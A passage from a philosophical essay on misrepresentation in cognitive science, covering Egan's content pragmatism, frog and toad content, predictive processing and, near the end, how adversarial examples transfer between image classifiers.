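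Egan's view and fictionalism are closer on error. Egan holds that mental states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss", so on both views there was no mistake in the cell before anyone described it. But Egan can treat the description as true rather than as pretence. On this reading, "the state misrepresented the shadow" is like the remark that Betelgeuse is in Orion, which is true even though people drew the constellation and could have drawn it differently. A fictionalist treats it like the remark that Orion is a hunter, which is true only in the story.

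All this depends on identifying vehicles without relying on their contents. Mace and Roskies doubt that neuroscientists can do this, and suspect that Egan's position will collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or full realism. Pragmatism about vehicles would remove much of what separates Egan from the fictionalist. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that a theorist looking for vehicles must look for activity that correlates with something like a feature of the stimulus or an aspect of behaviour. This concession probably does Egan's position little harm, because a theorist can look for activity that correlates with edges without yet treating it as true or false of them.

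### Failing without being false

A frog will snap at a small metal pellet much as it snaps at a fly. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would say that the frog has failed, because snapping is supposed to get it food. They would deny that any inner state of the frog falsely represented the pellet as a fly.

Hutto and Myin defend radical enactivism, which explains basic cognition through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings and holds that such cognition has no content. In a 2013 passage that Egan quotes, they argue that reliable correlation can't produce content, even with added devices whose biological function is to respond to what correlates. They call this the *hard problem of content*. On their view, a creature can fail to perform a biological function without making any claim about the world that could be false.

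Radical enactivists view the frog much as most people view the immune system in hay fever. The immune system reacts to harmless pollen as though it were a threat, which does the person no good. We may say it "mistakes" pollen for a parasite, but few people think immune cells have beliefs about parasites.

This is close to a failure of fit, which doesn't involve content about the world either. But a failure of fit occurs only when a system computes its usual mathematical function. An enactivist can also say that a damaged frog has failed, and doesn't have to say that the frog computes anything.

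Egan and the enactivist also differ in where the standard for success comes from. Egan takes it from the ability that a theorist sets out to explain. If the enactivist takes it from what the frog's behaviour is *for*, then a frog that misses a fly has failed whether or not anyone is trying to explain how frogs catch flies. Failure then depends less on our descriptions than it does for Egan, although nothing in the frog is false. This also brings the enactivist close to Shea, who would agree that the frog failed but add that one of its states was wrong.

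Radical enactivists don't deny content to all thought. Hutto and Myin write in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that cognition is not "always and everywhere" grounded in states with content. They think that people who have learned to use language can make claims and judgements that are really false. On this view, someone who says "there's a step there" about a shadow has said something false, even if nothing in their early visual system was false. Egan's 2025 book, by contrast, treats the content of ordinary beliefs as a gloss too. So radical enactivism goes further than Egan in denying content to frogs, but not in its account of people's judgements.

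Hutto and Myin also think that deflationary arguments, if they succeed, support their own view that some cognition has no content. If calling something a representation is just a convenient way of labelling it, and its content explains nothing, they see little reason to posit representations.

Egan answers the hard problem by keeping content but confining it to the gloss. On her account, an enactive model would posit representations if it identified vehicles and a theorist assigned them contents. This is a reason to keep *calling* the frog's state a representation. But if the state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, it isn't false apart from a gloss, and that is most of what Hutto and Myin want to say about the frog.

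### Does the brain compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian?

In reply to Matthen, Egan admitted that physical systems compute mathematical functions only under idealization. Kirchhoff turns this into an objection in his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, arguing that computational models describe an idealized system and that Egan mistakes properties of the model for properties of the brain.

His main example is Marr's filter. Its mathematical description is

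∇²[G(x, y) ∗ I(x, y)]

where I is the light intensity at each point, G is the Gaussian that does the smoothing, ∗ is the operation that applies it across the image, and ∇² is the Laplacian. Kirchhoff, in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, finds an idealization in each part:

- The intensity is continuous and free of noise, but the input to a real eye is noisy.
- The smoothing extends over an infinite domain, because a Gaussian never quite reaches zero. Neurons can't add up infinitely many contributions.
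- The Laplacian is exact, with infinite precision and no randomness.

The second differences used earlier for the row of six numbers also only approximate the second derivative. If intensity along a line is x⁴, the exact second derivative at x = 1 is 12. With points one unit apart, the second difference is 0 − 2 + 16 = 14. With points half a unit apart, and after dividing by the square of the spacing, it is 12.5. At a tenth of a unit it is 12.02. Smaller spacings bring the result as close to 12 as we like, but no finite spacing gives exactly 12.

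Kirchhoff compares the Laplacian of a Gaussian filter to the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero. Physicists use the law without concluding that real molecules exert no forces on each other. He thinks vision scientists can likewise use the filter without concluding that any neural system computes it. He would therefore reject realism about mathematical content as well as cognitive content.

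In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan replies that an idealized description can still be literal. The mathematical description is approximately true of the brain, and scientists can revise it as they learn more about behaviour and neural circuits. It describes a real property, the causal organization that lets an organism detect edges. Colours on a map may represent heights or political boundaries, or just make the map easier to read, so we always have to ask which of a model's features to attribute to its target.

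Egan also objects that if noise and idealization stop brains from computing, as Kirchhoff argues, then laptops don't compute either. In the discussion that followed, Egan asked what computing a function could require beyond a causal organization that we can map to it, since we can't "force the mathematics into the world". Kirchhoff answered that a system might be interpretable as computing a function without actually computing it.

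In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff does not accept that there are no physical computers. He says a computer can't compute the exact Laplacian of a Gaussian but can compute it to any chosen finite precision. He also holds that we have no evidence that nervous systems compute at all.

This position seems unstable. If an approximation is good enough for a laptop, Kirchhoff needs to explain why a rougher one isn't good enough for a brain. One reason might be that engineers built the laptop to follow a finite procedure, such as taking second differences, and can check that it does. But neuroscientists can also look for a finite procedure in the brain. If they found neurons that took weighted sums over small patches of the image, Egan could say that the brain, though noisy like the laptop, computes those sums, and that the Laplacian of a Gaussian is a convenient description of the result.

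Kirchhoff's position also has a drawback outside the study of the brain. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson interprets Kirchhoff's book as claiming that some scientific theories are neither true nor false, a view very few philosophers have held since the logical empiricists.

### If nothing in the brain computes

Egan understands miscomputation as a gap between idealized competence and actual performance. Kirchhoff sees the same gap as a difference between a model and the thing it models.

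The ideal gas law predicts that one mole of any gas will fill 22.41 litres at 0 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure, but a mole of carbon dioxide fills about 22.26. The 0.15 litre difference measures the law's inaccuracy, not a mistake by the gas. If Kirchhoff is right, we should think of the drinker's reach in the same way. The 5 centimetres would measure how inaccurately the subtraction model describes the drinker, and switching to the pharmacologist's model would remove that inaccuracy without correcting anything in the drinker's brain.

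Egan can reply that only some gaps count as mistakes. Even a sober person's hand doesn't land exactly at the position given by the subtraction. If the cup is 8 centimetres wide, a hand aimed at its middle can be 1 centimetre off and still grasp it, but not 5. We can therefore use the task to decide how much inaccuracy to attribute to idealization and how much to call a miscalculation. Carbon dioxide has no task that could set such a limit. This distinction is reasonable, but it again makes miscomputation depend on the theorist's choice of task, since someone who studied threading needles would tolerate far less than a centimetre of error.

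Even on Kirchhoff's view, the drinker's brain behaves differently than it does when sober, and the hand misses the cup. The shadow case can also still count as a failure of fit, but the failure would have to be defined by the system's usual causal process instead of its usual mathematical function. The system would go through that process, and in deep shadow the process wouldn't help the person find the cup.

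## Does an error depend on what the explainer wants to know?

Suppose someone flicks a plastic pellet past a frog, and the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows the pellet. Egan and the realists could agree about everything that happened in the frog's eye and brain, and that the frog got no food. They would still disagree about whether an inner state of the frog was wrong about the pellet. For Egan, the answer depends on what we are trying to explain about frogs. Realists find this hard to accept, because whether the frog made a mistake seems to be a fact about the frog.

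### One frog and three contents

The pellet sets off an inner state that triggers the frog's tongue. As Egan notes, philosophers who base content on teleological function have at various times taken this state to mean *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. The choice affects when the frog is wrong:

| Assigned content | A fly | An edible beetle | A plastic pellet | Nothing there (an electrode sets off the state) |
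|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fly* | Accurate | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| *Frog food* | Accurate | Accurate | Mistake | Mistake |
| *Small dark moving thing* | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Mistake |

In a comment on the precis of the 2025 book, Egan matches each content to something a theorist might want to explain. *Fly* suits a theorist interested in the frog's role in its environmental niche, *frog food* suits one asking how the process contributes to the frog's survival and well-being, and *small dark moving thing* suits one studying how the prey-catching mechanism works. Egan's earlier paper adds that *fly* emphasizes what normally causes the state, while *frog food* emphasizes its effects on the frog's nutrition. The contents pick out different parts of the same causal chain.

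In the frog's case, a more general content means that fewer responses count as errors, but this isn't always so. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, discusses toads, which hunt long things that move lengthwise, as worms do. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain fire rapidly when such a thing passes, even if it's a strip of cardboard. A stunned cricket dragged sideways normally doesn't have this effect, but it can if the toad has brain damage.

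If the firing means *food*, the healthy toad is wrong about the cardboard and the damaged toad is right about the cricket. If it means *worm-like thing*, these verdicts reverse. *Worm-like thing* would suit a researcher studying how the damage affected the toad's vision, because it counts the abnormal response as the error. For someone studying how toads get enough to eat, the damaged toad has made no error, because it has found food.

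### Does the mistake come and go with our curiosity?

A biologist might study the frog's visual cells in the morning and what the animals in its pond eat in the afternoon. In the morning the biologist counts the frog's response to the pellet as accurate, and in the afternoon as a mistake. It seems absurd that the frog could become wrong when only the biologist's interest has changed.

The complaint could be about any of three claims:

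- *The causal facts depend on interests.* What set off the frog's state, and what such states correlate with in the pond, would vary with what the biologist wants to know.
- *The standard depends on interests.* The biologist's aims would help to settle what has to be there for the state to count as accurate.
- *The verdict depends on interests even once we have a standard.* After assigning the content *fly*, the biologist could still decide whether the pellet counts as a mistake.

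Egan rejects the claim about causal facts. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she calls the stimulus features that correlate with neural activity "objective determinants of content", and says the relation between these features and the vehicle is an essential part of the theory. A biologist's interests affect which correlations the biologist looks for, but not whether the frog's state correlates with flies.

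Egan does not need the claim about verdicts either. Once a theorist has assigned the content *fly*, the state is wrong whenever it occurs without a fly, even if the theorist would prefer otherwise. Coelho Mollo (2017) similarly holds in *Content Pragmatism Defended* that we can assess a state for misrepresentation only after choosing a content for it.

So Egan needs only the claim that the standard depends on interests, which is much less strange than the complaint suggests. Whether a plank is long enough depends on which gap a carpenter wants to bridge, but the plank doesn't grow when the carpenter moves on to a narrower gap, and wanting it to reach doesn't make it reach. Likewise, the frog's state didn't change when the biologist's interests did. It was accurate about small dark moving things and wrong about food the whole time, and the biologist became interested in a different one of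 these facts.

This also applies to frogs that nobody has studied. If a frog snapped at a drifting seed a million years ago, a biologist today can apply the content *frog food* to its state and say that the frog was wrong, just as we can give the frog's weight in grams although nobody used grams then. On Egan's view, nothing made *frog food* the right standard for the ancient frog independently of what someone wants to explain.

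The biologist must also apply the standard consistently. Egan's interpretation function assigns contents to types of vehicle, and the same type occurs each time the frog snaps, so the content assigned when it snaps at a pellet must also make sense of the thousands of times it caught a fly. Coelho Mollo points out that if a state's content is indeterminate, we can usually find some content that makes it accurate. If the biologist could choose a new content for every snap, the state could mean *fly* when there was a fly and *pellet* when there was a pellet, and the frog would never be wrong.

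### How much choice does the theorist have?

Egan's requirements of tracking and use, which ruled out share prices as the content of Marr's filter, also rule out *plastic pellet* as the content of the frog's state in a normal pond. The content *fly or plastic pellet* is harder to exclude. In a pond with no pellets, the state correlates with this condition exactly as well as with flies, so the tracking requirement doesn't exclude it. But if we want to explain how the frog feeds itself, we can exclude it by the use requirement, because swallowing pellets doesn't feed frogs. Coelho Mollo adds the pragmatic reason that theorists avoid contents that are too disjunctive.

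Other alternative contents remain possible but make no difference to error. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that observing speakers of an unknown language would never settle whether one of their words meant *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts attached to it. Observing a frog likewise would not settle whether it represents *fly* or *undetached fly part*. Egan says that theorists choose *fly* because public language already treats flies as things. But a plastic pellet contains no fly parts, so the frog is wrong about it on either content. The theorist's choice affects error only when some of the available contents are true of the object and others are not, as with Egan's three contents and the pellet.

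Neander would narrow the choice further. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what a toad eats, but the toad doesn't need it to eat or be eaten. To explain how the toad gets fed, a biologist can say that it recognizes certain visible features, and that things with those features are often nourishing. So an interest in ecology or nutrition is no reason to assign the contents *prey* or *food*. Neander thinks the relevant interest is in explaining cognitive capacities, and that in vision an animal must represent what is visible before it can represent something invisible, such as nutritional value. If so, the toad is right about the cardboard, and by the same reasoning the frog is right about the pellet, whatever the explainer wants to know.

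Neander also argues that when one state serves several capacities, its contents usually add up instead of competing. The toad's cells help it both recognize its target and turn towards it, so a single state could be right about what is there and wrong about where it is.

Neander seems right about the ecologist, and Egan's own view makes it hard for her to disagree. In a comment on Neander's essay, Egan says that the cognitive capacity under study is the main thing that fixes content, so an ecologist studying food webs is an odd person to consult about what a frog's state means. But the explainer still has some choice, because we can describe the capacity as catching prey or as detecting small moving things, and the frog's response to the pellet is a failure only on the first description. Realists who don't appeal to interests also disagree about the pellet. Shea's causal rule favours *fly*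 over any content about being small and black, so on his theory the frog made a mistake.

Suppose that two approaches to the frog are equally good in the long run, and that one assigns *food* and the other *small dark moving thing*. Neander replies that a realist could accept this and say that the state really has the first content relative to one approach and the second relative to the other. Coelho Mollo agrees that realism is compatible with theorists' assigning different contents. A pragmatist adds that there is no fact about what the state represents beyond these assignments. But once a realist has made content relative to an approach, both sides agree that the frog was wrong about food and right about small dark moving things, and they have little left to disagree about in the case of the pellet.

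### Not knowing what a state represents

Some realists think Egan draws too strong a conclusion from the fact that several contents are available. Ramsey (2021) argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary views either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism. Orlandi agrees with Ramsey about indeterminacy. We can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi adds that which contents are plausible depends on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it works in.

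Egan agrees about those limits, so "entirely" overstates her view. She can also reply that her argument isn't based on ignorance. If we don't know how many hairs are on someone's head, there is still a number, and counting would reveal it. But on Egan's view, knowing every causal fact about the frog, including its evolutionary history, wouldn't settle whether the state means *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*. A realist who thinks we just don't know the answer has to say what sort of fact we are missing.

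A realist might do better to accept that the content is partly indeterminate. A mountain has no exact boundary, but it exists, and its summit is clearly part of it. Similarly, when an electrode triggers the frog's state and nothing is in view, the state is wrong under all three contents in the table. The realist can call this a definite mistake without choosing among the three, and treat the pellet as a borderline case.

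Egan can accept the verdict about the electrode, because no acceptable gloss makes the state accurate there. She would add that the state isn't inaccurate until we give it some gloss. A realist can reply that if the verdict is the same under every acceptable gloss, saying that it depends on our interests adds little. But the realist can't say whether the frog was wrong about the pellet, while a pragmatist can answer once someone says what they want to explain.

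Coelho Mollo, who defends pragmatism, concedes to Ramsey that cases like Twin Visua don't refute realism. Pragmatists therefore have to claim that theorists assign different contents to the same states, in the same kind of organism and environment, because their purposes differ. Coelho Mollo regards this as largely an empirical question. The frog is an example of the right kind, but it is weak evidence because the three contents were proposed by philosophers. The evidence would be stronger if frog researchers changed what they say a cell represents when they move from one question to another.

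### Whose interests come first?

A biologist who wants to explain how frogs feed has a mental state about frogs and feeding, which Neander calls a "whopping big worry" for pragmatists. If the frog's state means *food* partly because of what the biologist wants to explain, we can ask what makes the biologist's aim about feeding. If it is about feeding because someone else finds it useful to describe the biologist that way, the same question arises about that person's purposes. If we stop at someone whose aims have content with no further explanation, we seem to be treating content as a basic feature of the world, which Neander thinks looks a lot like dualism.

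Coelho Mollo tries to stop the regress by restricting pragmatism to subpersonal states, such as the frog's. The content of people's aims and beliefs is of a different kind, and plausibly needs a different theory. That theory needn't be realist. Coelho Mollo mentions Daniel Dennett's view that, roughly, we have beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict what we do by attributing them to us. But it isn't obvious that this stops the regress, because someone who predicts our behaviour also has beliefs. Coelho Mollo acknowledges that pragmatism makes the content of subpersonal states depend on the content of people's states, which it doesn't explain. This reverses the usual strategy of explaining simple states first and then working up to beliefs.

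Egan's defence is that content is "quarantined" (Sprevak's word) in the gloss. The theory proper describes the frog's cells, what they correlate with and how they control its tongue. It doesn't mention the biologist's aims, and it would be just as true if there were no biologists. In the exchange with Neander, Egan says that the pragmatic choice of content therefore doesn't make the theory any less naturalistic.

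This is a good answer to the charge that cognitive science explains content by assuming it, since content doesn't appear in the explanation. But it doesn't explain how the biologist's aim comes to be about feeding, or therefore what ultimately makes the frog's response to the pellet a mistake. Egan told Neander that the account was meant to describe how cognitive scientists assign content. Neander replied that this made it less clear how much they disagreed, and Egan then added that she had never claimed to reveal the "real nature" of content. It is hard to read the 2025 book so modestly, since it extends the idea of a gloss to ordinary beliefs. In the precis, Egan says that attributing content to mental states is *always* pragmatically motivated.

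Egan might say that the biologist's interest influences the gloss only as a cause. Something in the biologist's brain leads to the word "food" appearing in a notebook, and a computational theory of the biologist could explain this without mentioning content or needing an earlier gloss. But the word sets a standard for the frog only if it means *food*, and Egan says that theorists take public language for granted when they assign contents. So we would still need to explain how public words get their meanings.

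Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, describes a practice that might help. When we explain people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs and desires, we attribute causes to it, but we also judge whether it is rational, and this encourages them to behave more rationally. Perhaps standards for people's errors develop in the same way. Children learn to use the word "food" partly because adults correct them, and the adults learned it from other adults. In that case there needn't have been a first person whose interests fixed everyone else's content, just as there needn't have been a first speaker of English. This is only a sketch, and a critic will point out that people who correct a child are presumably already thinking about food. Mace and Roskies raise the same doubt by asking whether pragmatism can explain the positing of a gloss "without remainder".

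A quicker way to end the regress is to adopt Chirimuuta's view that our ordinary understanding of people as having reasons doesn't have to be justified in causal terms. We can then take it for granted that the biologist's aims are about frogs. But Egan can't accept this while holding that all content is a gloss on something causal.

The regress is only a small problem for Egan's account of frogs, because everyone in this dispute agrees that biologists have aims. It is a bigger problem for the claim that *every* error is relative to a gloss. If the biologist glances at the pond and takes the pellet for a fly, and we appeal to the biologist's own interests to explain what makes this a mistake, we are assuming that the biologist already has contentful states.

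### Errors that a system can detect

The frog is unaware of the biologist's aims and of its own evolutionary history. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks this ignorance rules out most accounts of error. In *Interaction and Representation*, he requires that a system be capable of errors that it can detect for itself. A frog can't compare the history of its fly-detecting states with the pebble it has just snapped at, so if error depends on that history, only an outside observer could discover the error.

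Bickhard gives two reasons for the demand. The first is that if nothing can be wrong *for the system*, nothing can be right for it either, and so nothing represents anything for it. The second is that an animal can learn from its mistakes only if it can detect them. The demand counts against Egan's account at least as much as against the realists', since the frog has no access to the explainer's interests. Egan can reply that she never claimed the frog was wrong by its own standards.

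Bickhard's account begins with an animal that has to choose what to do next. A frog might be able to flick its tongue at a fly or jump into the water to avoid a hawk. On this account, the frog needs some internal indication of which actions are possible and what each is likely to lead to. The anticipated outcome must be an internal state of the frog. If it were something in the outside world, the frog would need to represent it, and Bickhard would be explaining representation in terms of representation. A simple pointer, like those in computer programs, can link an action to an internal state without representing anything. If the frog acts and doesn't enter the anticipated state, the indication was false and, as Bickhard puts it in *Interactivism*, is "falsified for the organism itself".

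Whether the frog can detect its error about the pellet then depends on which internal outcome it anticipates. If it anticipates only the feeling of something in its mouth, the pellet will produce this and the frog will detect nothing wrong. If it anticipates a later signal that nutrients have reached its gut, the signal won't come. Biologists could investigate which outcome the frog anticipates, for example by testing whether frogs that swallow pellets become less likely to snap at them. The answer wouldn't depend on whether the biologists were more interested in vision or in ecology.

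However, an animal can detect that it has failed without detecting what it was wrong about. Bickhard says that an action produces its anticipated outcome only if the environment meets certain conditions, which the animal presupposes without explicitly representing them. When the outcome doesn't occur, at least one presupposition was false. If the frog receives no signal from its gut, it may have swallowed plastic or missed the fly altogether. The missing signal is the same in both cases, and we can't use it to determine whether the original state meant *fly* or *frog food*. The signal might also be missing because the frog is ill, even though it caught a real fly and its state was accurate on all three contents.

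Bickhard's demand allows for mistakes that we never discover, because it requires only that errors be *potentially* detectable. Someone who takes a shadow for a step and turns back could have discovered the error by putting a foot on the supposed step. An early visual filter can't test its output in this way. Bickhard would say that the output is a form of *contact* with the environment, which helps to distinguish one kind of situation from another, but that it has no *content*. So Bickhard and Egan agree that the filter doesn't represent edges in its own right. Egan thinks theorists can usefully describe it as if it did, whereas Bickhard thinks doing so confuses contact with content.

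### When a prediction is out by three

Predictive processing seems to offer a clear example of a system that finds its own mistakes because, as Pain and Mann explain, the brain updates its models of the world in response to prediction errors. Suppose the brain predicts a signal of 8 and receives 5, a difference of 3. If it lowers its prediction by half the difference, it will predict 6.5 next time. If the signal stays at 5, the difference will shrink to 1.5, then to 0.75 after another correction, so the predictions improve without any help from a theorist.

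It is less clear that the difference of 3 shows that the brain was wrong about the world. Suppose a person is holding a cup, and the signal from their hand normally equals the cup's weight in hundreds of grams:

| Condition of the hand | Cup's weight | Signal predicted | Signal received | Difference | Does the prediction match the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 g | 8 | 5 | 3 | No |
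| Numb | 800 g | 8 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Oversensitive | 500 g | 8 | 8 | 0 | No |

When the hand is numb, the prediction matches the cup's weight, and "correcting" it to 6.5 makes the match worse. When the hand is oversensitive, the prediction doesn't match the weight, but it does match the hand's signal, so the difference is zero. So the brain can receive an error signal when it is right about the cup and receive none when it is wrong. Egan could describe all three cases as a subtraction that usually helps to guide behaviour, because hands usually give accurate signals.

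The brain performs the same subtraction whether we take the 8 to represent a signal or a weight, so we must choose what the prediction was about before we can say that the difference measures an error in it. Someone who objects that the brain was predicting the signal, not the weight, has already made that choice. On that reading, the difference measures the error exactly, because the prediction was wrong whenever the difference was 3 and right when it was 0.

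Even so, the brain in this example does more than subtract. When a thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C, the difference is again 3, but nobody would say that the thermostat was wrong to expect 20. The difference turns on the heating, which changes the room, whereas in the brain it changes the prediction. These causal facts limit what a theorist can reasonably say about each system. A theorist who glossed the thermostat's setting as a belief about the room's temperature would struggle to explain why the thermostat never revises it, however cold the room gets.

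So how a system corrects itself gives us a reason, independent of our interests, to treat the brain's 8 as something like an expectation and the thermostat's 20 as a target. It doesn't settle what the expectation is about, but the rest of the system may help. Suppose the prediction also determines how hard the person lifts. If their hand is numb and the cup weighs 800 grams, lowering the prediction to 6.5 brings it closer to the signal, but the person then lifts too weakly to raise the cup. Anyone explaining how people pick up cups would have good reason to say that the prediction was about the weight.

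## Does misrepresentation explain anything that a failure of fit does not?

The person with the numb hand lifts the 800-gram cup too weakly because their brain has lowered its prediction to 6.5. If the prediction was about the cup's weight, we can explain the weak lift by saying that the brain took the cup to be lighter than it was. We can also explain it causally, by describing the weak signal from the hand, the correction that followed and the effect of the lower prediction on the muscles. On Egan's view, the causal explanation is already complete, and calling the prediction false just makes it easier to follow.

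Facchin thinks that such descriptions sometimes leave out what matters. Suppose a brain region miscalculates the square root of 75. This doesn't explain why someone fails to grasp a cup unless the 75 stands for something relevant, such as an estimate of depth. In this case, Egan can answer that the ecological component includes the fact that the region's activity normally varies with depth and helps steer the hand. Facchin's main example is meant to block this answer too.

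### A known function and a surprising error

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered in a way people hardly notice to make a neural network mislabel it. These networks are classifiers, which take in the numbers that make up an image and give a probability for each label on a fixed list.

Facchin argues that mathematical content can explain a pattern of failures only if the two vary together, as the size of the drinker's computed vector varies with the size of the overshoot. Classifiers seem not to meet this condition. An image that fools one network is likely to fool another "in the exact same way", yet any two networks contain different numbers, even if they share a design and a training set. So the same error occurs with different mathematical contents. Facchin adds that the explanations researchers have proposed so far rely heavily on cognitive content.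 Egan allows such content to serve as a stand-in while scientists look for the mathematical function, but the engineers who build classifiers know the functions from the start, and adversarial examples still surprised them.

The surprise shows less than Facchin suggests, since we can know a function without knowing all its interesting values. The formula x² + x + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39, and someone who can see the whole formula might still expect this to continue. At 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

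Adversarial examples were discovered in much the same way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the network's mathematical function to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. So they could find the errors from the function once they looked for them, even though the network's arithmetic was correct.

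The errors that networks share are harder to explain, because we can't tell from one network's function why another network should fail on the same image.

### How often do the errors carry over?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether shared errors depend on shared training data. They divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. They then altered a separate set of test images until A got every one wrong, and gave these images to B and C. The table shows how many each network mislabelled.

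| Images | B (same half as A) | C (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered just enough to fool A | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| With random noise of about the same strength | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered more strongly in the same direction | 98% | 43% |
| With random noise of that greater strength | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Facchin cites this study in arguing that no ecological component can help. A classifier's only contact with the world is its training data, and Facchin says that changing the data doesn't seem to affect how classifiers respond to adversarial examples. But the table shows that it can have a large effect. With the stronger alterations, C made fewer than half as many errors as B. The effect was smaller with images altered just enough to fool B. These fooled A 6.25% of the time and C 5.1%.

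C still did much worse on these images than on noisy ones, so some of the errors carried over. But the two halves came from a single collection, and their digits look much alike. Szegedy and colleagues changed the sample but not the environment. If networks share errors because they pick up the same regularities, we would expect some of the errors to survive this change.

The phrase "in the exact same way" is also too strong. The table counts errors of any kind, so B and C may have given different wrong answers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the answers of networks that choose among 1,000 labels. When two networks both mislabelled an altered image, they gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. Two networks that picked wrong labels at random would agree about 0.1% of the time. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks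 on ImageNet* (2021) notes that an attacker who wants a second network to give one *particular* wrong label has much less success than one who will accept any error. The agreement between networks therefore needs explaining, but it is weaker than Facchin's argument assumes.

### Patterns that predict the label

Facchin first discusses an explanation from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image x and gives a number. If the correct label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly* useful when the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made whichever allowed change to each image lowers y × f(x) the most.

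Suppose a faint texture measures +0.5 in every photograph of a cat and −0.5 in every photograph of a dog. Its sign then predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who can shift any measurement by 1 can change these values to −0.5 for cats and +0.5 for dogs, so that the texture indicates the wrong animal. If a measure of ear shape gives +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, the same attack only moves it to +9 and −9, and it still indicates the right one. A network that relies on the texture will therefore do well on ordinary photographs and badly on altered ones.

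To show that real networks use such brittle features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They altered each image slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, and made that the image's label in the new set. Every cat might still look like a cat but be labelled "dog". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

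| Training set | Accuracy on ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on a simplified version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class given the same wrong label throughout | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary cats dogs. The networks in the last row scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the tiny alterations must have carried information that also helps with real photographs.

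This suggests why errors carry over between networks. Two networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same brittle features, and an alteration that exploits those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned best from the mislabelled images.

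### The same regularities and a different task

Egan can use this result against Facchin. A classifier's ecological component covers the photographs it learned from and others like them, in which the texture goes with dogs. That fact, together with the network's function, explains why it labels an altered cat "dog". The network still computes its usual function, but in the altered photograph the texture no longer goes with a dog. This is a failure of fit, as in the case of the shadow that falls across the wall.

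Whether the network has made an error then depends on its task. If we wanted it to identify the texture in an image, "dog" would be the right answer for the altered cat. We count that answer as wrong because we wanted the network to sort pictures as people do. Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) whether we would use such features ourselves if we could recognize them. A birdwatcher with unusually sharp eyes might use a texture that reliably separates two species. We would hardly call this a mistake unless someone had painted the birds to change their apparent texture.

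Facchin replies that cognitive content enters this explanation indirectly, because the definition of a feature is meant to capture the everyday idea of a property that a system represents, and because whether a feature counts as robust depends on which images people find similar. Robustness does depend on human similarity judgments, but these concern what people represent. They help to define the task without showing what content the network's states have. The definition of a feature requires only that a number correlate with a label. Someone could find the texture, measure its correlation with "dog" and predict the network's errors without deciding whether the network represents anything.

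Recent work mostly supports the link between shared errors and shared regularities, but also shows that regularities aren't the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated adversarial examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in one particular network. They altered images to fool one network, then tested those images on four others trained in the same way from different random starting points. With the smallest alterations they tried, 64.3% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other networks, compared with 0.2% when the alterations were eight times as large.

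*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that whether an adversarial example made for one detector also fools another depends on whether the two share a basic design or earlier training, as well as on whether they share data. It also found that the importance of each factor varies with the method of attack. Egan can accept this, since the theory proper includes a system's algorithms and structures as well as its environment.

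Mathematicians can derive some shared errors without mentioning what networks represent. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that if two classifiers make almost no ordinary errors on data of a certain kind, some adversarial alterations must cause errors in both. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions on the data that guarantee transfer between simple models, and describes cases in which transfer fails.

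### Different numbers, same mistake

Facchin's claim that the networks have different mathematical contents still needs an answer. Their internal numbers do differ, but the numbers can differ while the relations among them stay the same.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that have to represent more classes than they have internal dimensions. Such a network gives each class a direction, and the directions have to overlap. Here are two tiny networks with three classes and two dimensions:

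| Class | Direction in network A | Direction in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Horse | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Each network multiplies each class's direction by the amount of evidence for that class and adds the results. It then scores each class by taking the dot product of this sum with the class's direction.

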